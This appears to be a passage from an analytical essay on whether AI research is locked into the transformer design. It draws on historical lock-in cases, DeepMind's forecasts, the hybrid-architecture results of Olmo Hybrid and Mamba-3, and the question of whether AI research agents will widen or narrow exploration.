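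Topics are also an imperfect guide to designs. A paper on medical scans and a paper on translation count as different topics even if both use the same kind of network, so topics can become more diverse while designs become less so. Symbolic methods, and statistical methods other than deep learning, made up a shrinking share of AI papers, which is stronger evidence that designs were narrowing. But the total number of papers was growing so fast that work on these methods may still have increased.

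More recent data show a longer decline across computer science as a whole. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, measuring how much vocabulary randomly chosen pairs of papers shared. Papers in mathematics and physics stayed about as different as before, while papers in computer science became steadily more alike as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI. The trend began well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

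Part of this could come from the growth of AI within computer science. If a fifth of all papers are about AI, two random papers are both about AI 4 percent of the time. If half are, the figure is 25 percent. The average pair of papers then becomes more alike even if AI researchers are exploring as many ideas as before.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that between 2020 and 2025 AI research moved away from improving model architectures (the basic arrangement of a network) and towards reasoning, perception and interaction. Utterback's account of industries would predict this shift once a dominant design has settled, but we would also expect it if the architecture were good enough and other problems were more urgent.

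### Why Google DeepMind expects the present approach to last

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for future AI systems by assuming that the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future. They define the paradigm broadly, as scaling up computing power and data, relying on learning and search, and finding algorithms that use both resources more efficiently. Replacing the transformer with another large neural network would therefore not end the paradigm. Their examples of changes that would end it are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains.

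They argue that the approach is still producing better models, and that computing power, data and efficiency can plausibly keep growing at their past rates until about 2030. They then give three reasons why a rival is unlikely to displace the approach.

The present approach has a first-mover advantage in money and skills. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and companies have bought equipment that a new paradigm could not use as efficiently. Universities and employers have also trained workers for the present approach. Coursera, an online teaching company, had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023.

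Companies also have less reason to fund rival approaches while the current one keeps improving. Unproven research is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and a successful rival could make existing equipment and skills less valuable. Finally, Shah and colleagues know of no alternative, mature or new, that comes close to competing with the current approach.

The advantage in money and skills and the weaker incentive to fund rivals are also causes of lock-in, and they would help keep the present approach in place whether or not it was the best one. This is no objection to Shah and colleagues' argument, which is a forecast, but it means they could be right that the approach will persist even if AI is stuck. Only the lack of a competitor bears on whether the approach is the best one, and that evidence is ambiguous, because a design that few people fund will show little progress even if it is good.

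Sunk cost is probably the weakest of these causes. A company whose computing capacity quadruples every year bought three-quarters of it in the past twelve months, so it resembles a new American mill more than an old one with a waterwheel. The chips on sale, the software that runs on them and its engineers' knowledge limit its choice.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if training costs keep growing, so does the reward for finding a cheaper method, but they still expect the current approach to attract the vast majority of research money.

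They write that many of their safety plans would "no longer be appropriate" if a new paradigm took over, but that the plan would fail "relatively gracefully" if AI progress merely stalled, because the dangers would also recede. The plan depends on judging an AI system's actions well enough to train it on those judgements, and on monitoring what it does. They also set aside the danger that a system's goals might change as it reasons, partly because present architectures can do only limited step-by-step reasoning. A new architecture might not have that limit.

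Staying with one design can therefore help safety researchers get to know it, much as nuclear regulators know the light-water reactor. A buyer comparing performance would miss this benefit. But if researchers prepare only for the present design, they will be less ready for a different one.

### Researchers who are betting on something else

Investors are funding rivals despite these disadvantages. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, describes several. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling up language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which learn how the world works and predict the results of actions. LeCun's design predicts a compressed summary of the important information rather than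 every word or pixel. A robot using an earlier version built at Meta could move objects it had not encountered before.

World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, also raised $1 billion for world models, and a smaller company, Odyssey, raised $310 million. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. Silver wants systems to learn entirely by trial and error, without imitating human data. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic methods, raised $13.5 million.

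Together these companies have raised at least $3.3 billion, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view that people who believe in a neglected design will pay to promote it. None has yet built a general rival to the language model. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Improving world models will require much more data, ideally first-person video of people doing ordinary tasks, which is harder to collect than text.

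The established companies are hedging too. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, to study new architectures. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. A company can therefore sell transformers while looking for their replacement, as AT&T did with its operators and mechanical switches.

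How soon a replacement might come is largely guesswork. Scott Alexander offered a rough method in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for *t* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another *x* years is

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so this calculation gives a 50 percent chance of an advance of the same size within another nine years, and a 25 percent chance by 2029. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 50 percent chance of an advance of that size within sixteen years and a 25 percent chance within about five.

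The formula also gives a 10 percent chance that nothing as important as the transformer arrives for another 81 years, because it uses no information about AI research except its age. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and later AI systems doing research, will probably make advances come faster than the formula predicts.

Alexander also argues that companies will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, then continue as before. Some historical cases suggest that this is optimistic. When utilities lost interest in one reactor design, the alternatives were not ready, because nobody had built enough of them to fix their faults. Alexander would reply that a new AI design can use existing computers, and that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling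 up. That does distinguish AI from reactors, provided that the new design runs well on the same chips.

### Hybrid models

The best-tested alternatives keep parts of the transformer and replace the rest. A recurrent network reads a passage in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its work grows only in proportion to the passage's length. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they could not process a passage in parallel. Newer ones use simpler arithmetic that chips can run in parallel, but their limited memory makes them worse at recalling exact details. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers to get the strengths of both.

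*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a controlled experiment. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, had already trained Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones, otherwise kept the same design, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

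| Measure | Transformer (Olmo 3) | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Training text needed for the same error in predicting web text | 100% | 65% |
| Training text needed for the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 100% | 51% |
| Score on a harder version of MMLU, after the second training stage | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Score on a programming test, after the first training stage | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Score on the same programming test, after the second stage | 17.8 | 17.7 |
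| Score on finding and using information in a short passage (4,000 tokens) | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Score on the same tasks in a long passage (64,000 tokens) | 70.9 | 85.0 |

The hybrid was better overall, though not on every test. The two models were also not perfectly matched, because Ai2 had slightly changed the training data and settings in the second stage. On long passages, the hybrid scored 76.9 with the method that Olmo 3 used to keep track of word order, 6 points better than the transformer. A newer method of doing this added another 8 points.

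AI developers regularly make savings as large as the hybrid's 35 to 49 percent. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the hybrid's saving equals five to eight months of ordinary progress. A developer that stayed with the transformer and improved it in other ways could match the hybrid's present performance within a year, though the hybrid would probably improve as well.

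*Mamba-3* (2026) presents a recurrent design with no attention layers. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 2.2 points higher than comparable transformers on a set of language tests. Both experiments used models far smaller than the most capable ones, and an advantage in small models may not hold in larger ones. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the leading American companies publish little about their architectures.

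Several companies have already adopted hybrids. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo Hybrid, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 in *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* (Interconnects). When Ai2 (2026) announced Olmo Hybrid in March, it said that researchers still disagreed about whether hybrids were worth the cost of scaling up. Software is one obstacle. According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), a site that summarises other people's posts, the standard programs for running language models handle the new layers slowly and sometimes inaccurately, which cancels some of the expected savings. Hooker's argument implies this kind of trouble, but companies have adopted hybrids anyway.

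### Is AI stuck?

AI is still improving. The news site Transformer reported in July 2026 that scaling was still making models better, with little hard evidence that this would soon stop. If the trends that Shah and colleagues cite have continued, the effective computing power of the largest training runs also grows about elevenfold each year, because the runs use four times as much computing power and the methods become nearly three times as efficient. But the Newcomen engine also improved while its basic design stayed the same. Fast progress does not prove that no other design would have done better, and it gives companies less reason to look for one. The four questions from the beginning therefore need a separate answer for each alternative.

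| Alternative | Available now? | Better? | What holds it back? | Would changing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers | Yes | Probably, in small models | Immature software, little experience at large scale | Probably, if the savings hold at large scale |
| World models and learning purely by trial and error | Only for narrow tasks | Unknown | Lack of data, money and a proven method | Unknown |
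| Methods that don't rely on matrix multiplication | Mostly as small experiments | Unknown | Chips and software | Unknown |

Hybrids of transformers and recurrent designs give little support to the idea of lock-in. Mamba, the recurrent design that drew wide attention to this approach, appeared in December 2023, and well-known companies had released hybrids within about two years. London's waterworks took much longer to try Cornish engines. Hybrids spread quickly partly because they run on the same chips as transformers, so developers did not have to wait for anyone else to change.

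Rising training costs also increase the incentive to switch from the transformer. Switching has a one-off cost for software, testing and retraining engineers, while a more efficient architecture saves a share of the cost of every training run. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2024. Suppose switching costs ten times what a hybrid would save on this year's run. If that growth continued and the cost of switching stayed the same, the saving on a single run would exceed the cost of switching in less than three years.

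World models and learning by trial and error are a different case, because nobody knows how good they would be at full scale. Liebowitz and Margolis dismissed claims about undeveloped designs like these as hypothetical. Such claims may still be testable here within a few years, since the new companies have enough money to build large models. A failure would be only partial evidence against these approaches, as it was for the first gas-cooled reactors.

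The strongest candidate for lock-in is the reliance on matrix multiplication. If a new design needs a different chip, its inventor cannot remove that obstacle alone. In this respect AI most resembles AT&T's telephone system, in which one part could not change without the others. AT&T owned all the parts of its system, whereas no single company owns all the parts of AI, although Google comes close because it designs its own chips and trains its own models. However, nobody has identified a method that would clearly be better on another chip. The human brain shows that intelligence can run on very little power with different machinery, but not that engineers could build such a machine at a reasonable cost.

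By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, then, nobody has shown a remediable inefficiency in AI. The hybrid comes closest, and companies are already adopting it.

The public might still gain from more exploration than companies choose to fund. As in Cowan's model, the developer who tests an unusual design pays for the test, while everyone learns from the result. Ai2's published experiment, for example, benefits companies that did not pay for it. Klinger and colleagues make this argument for public support of neglected AI research, but accept that governments would struggle to know which designs to fund and would need a great deal of money to have much effect.

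### Will AI research agents explore or entrench?

AI systems increasingly do AI research, which could make neglected designs cheaper to test but could also make the present design harder to abandon. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes both possibilities for science in general.

The hopeful argument is that AI models have learned from a record that includes abandoned ideas, and can match those ideas with current problems more thoroughly than any person could. Models also have no career to protect and no years of training in one method. But if AI speeds up work within the existing framework, researchers give up more by leaving it. Mabrok thinks most scientific uses of AI today speed up work within existing frameworks, but gives no count.

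The claim that AI models have no attachments is doubtful. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) compared the scores that two models gave to published articles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B tended to score articles on viruses, genes and cells higher than those on surveys, patients and students, which might reflect real differences in quality. But Google's Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. The two sets of scores cannot both be right, so at least one model is biased. If research agents or funding bodies rely on such scores, these biases could influence which ideas get tested.

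So far, AI does not seem to have narrowed science much. Bekkerman and colleagues found that most trends in scientific writing continued after 2022 without a clear break. But their data end in 2025 and cover papers people wrote with AI's help, not research carried out by AI agents.

The effect on exploration depends on why an unusual design is expensive to test. Suppose that testing a familiar design costs $1 million in computing, and that an unfamiliar one also needs $4 million of engineering to write efficient software, making it five times as expensive to test. If AI agents do the engineering for a tenth of the price, the total falls to $1.4 million, only 40% more than for the familiar design. But agents may be better at writing kinds of software they have seen many times. If they only halve the engineering cost, the unfamiliar design still costs three times as much to test.

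Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects this kind of reinforcement in the software industry and calls it the "software engineering lottery". AI coding agents, tools, tests and engineers' skills develop together, so companies end up with the methods that fit the agents they have. A company that organizes all its work around one provider's agents may also find it expensive to switch. Schieferdecker bases this on research into cloud computing and on the theories of Arthur and Hooker, not on measurements of companies that use AI agents.

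Agents could be most useful where several things have to change at once. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest using AI to search for chips and algorithms that work well together. An engineer who improves one at a time may never find such a pair, just as the builder of the wooden aircraft, considering the larger engine and the metal frame separately, rejected both. Simulation could make the search much cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay to manufacture the chip and wait for it to be made.

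AI might also find the transformer's successor without anyone setting out to replace it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that a scaled-up language model "might invent a way" to learn continually, which current models cannot do, but he does not expect this soon. Others in the field expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Even then, the companies that own these systems will decide what they work on. Experiments on large models will still need a lot of computing power, and a company that can use that power to improve its current product every month will have a strong reason to do that first.
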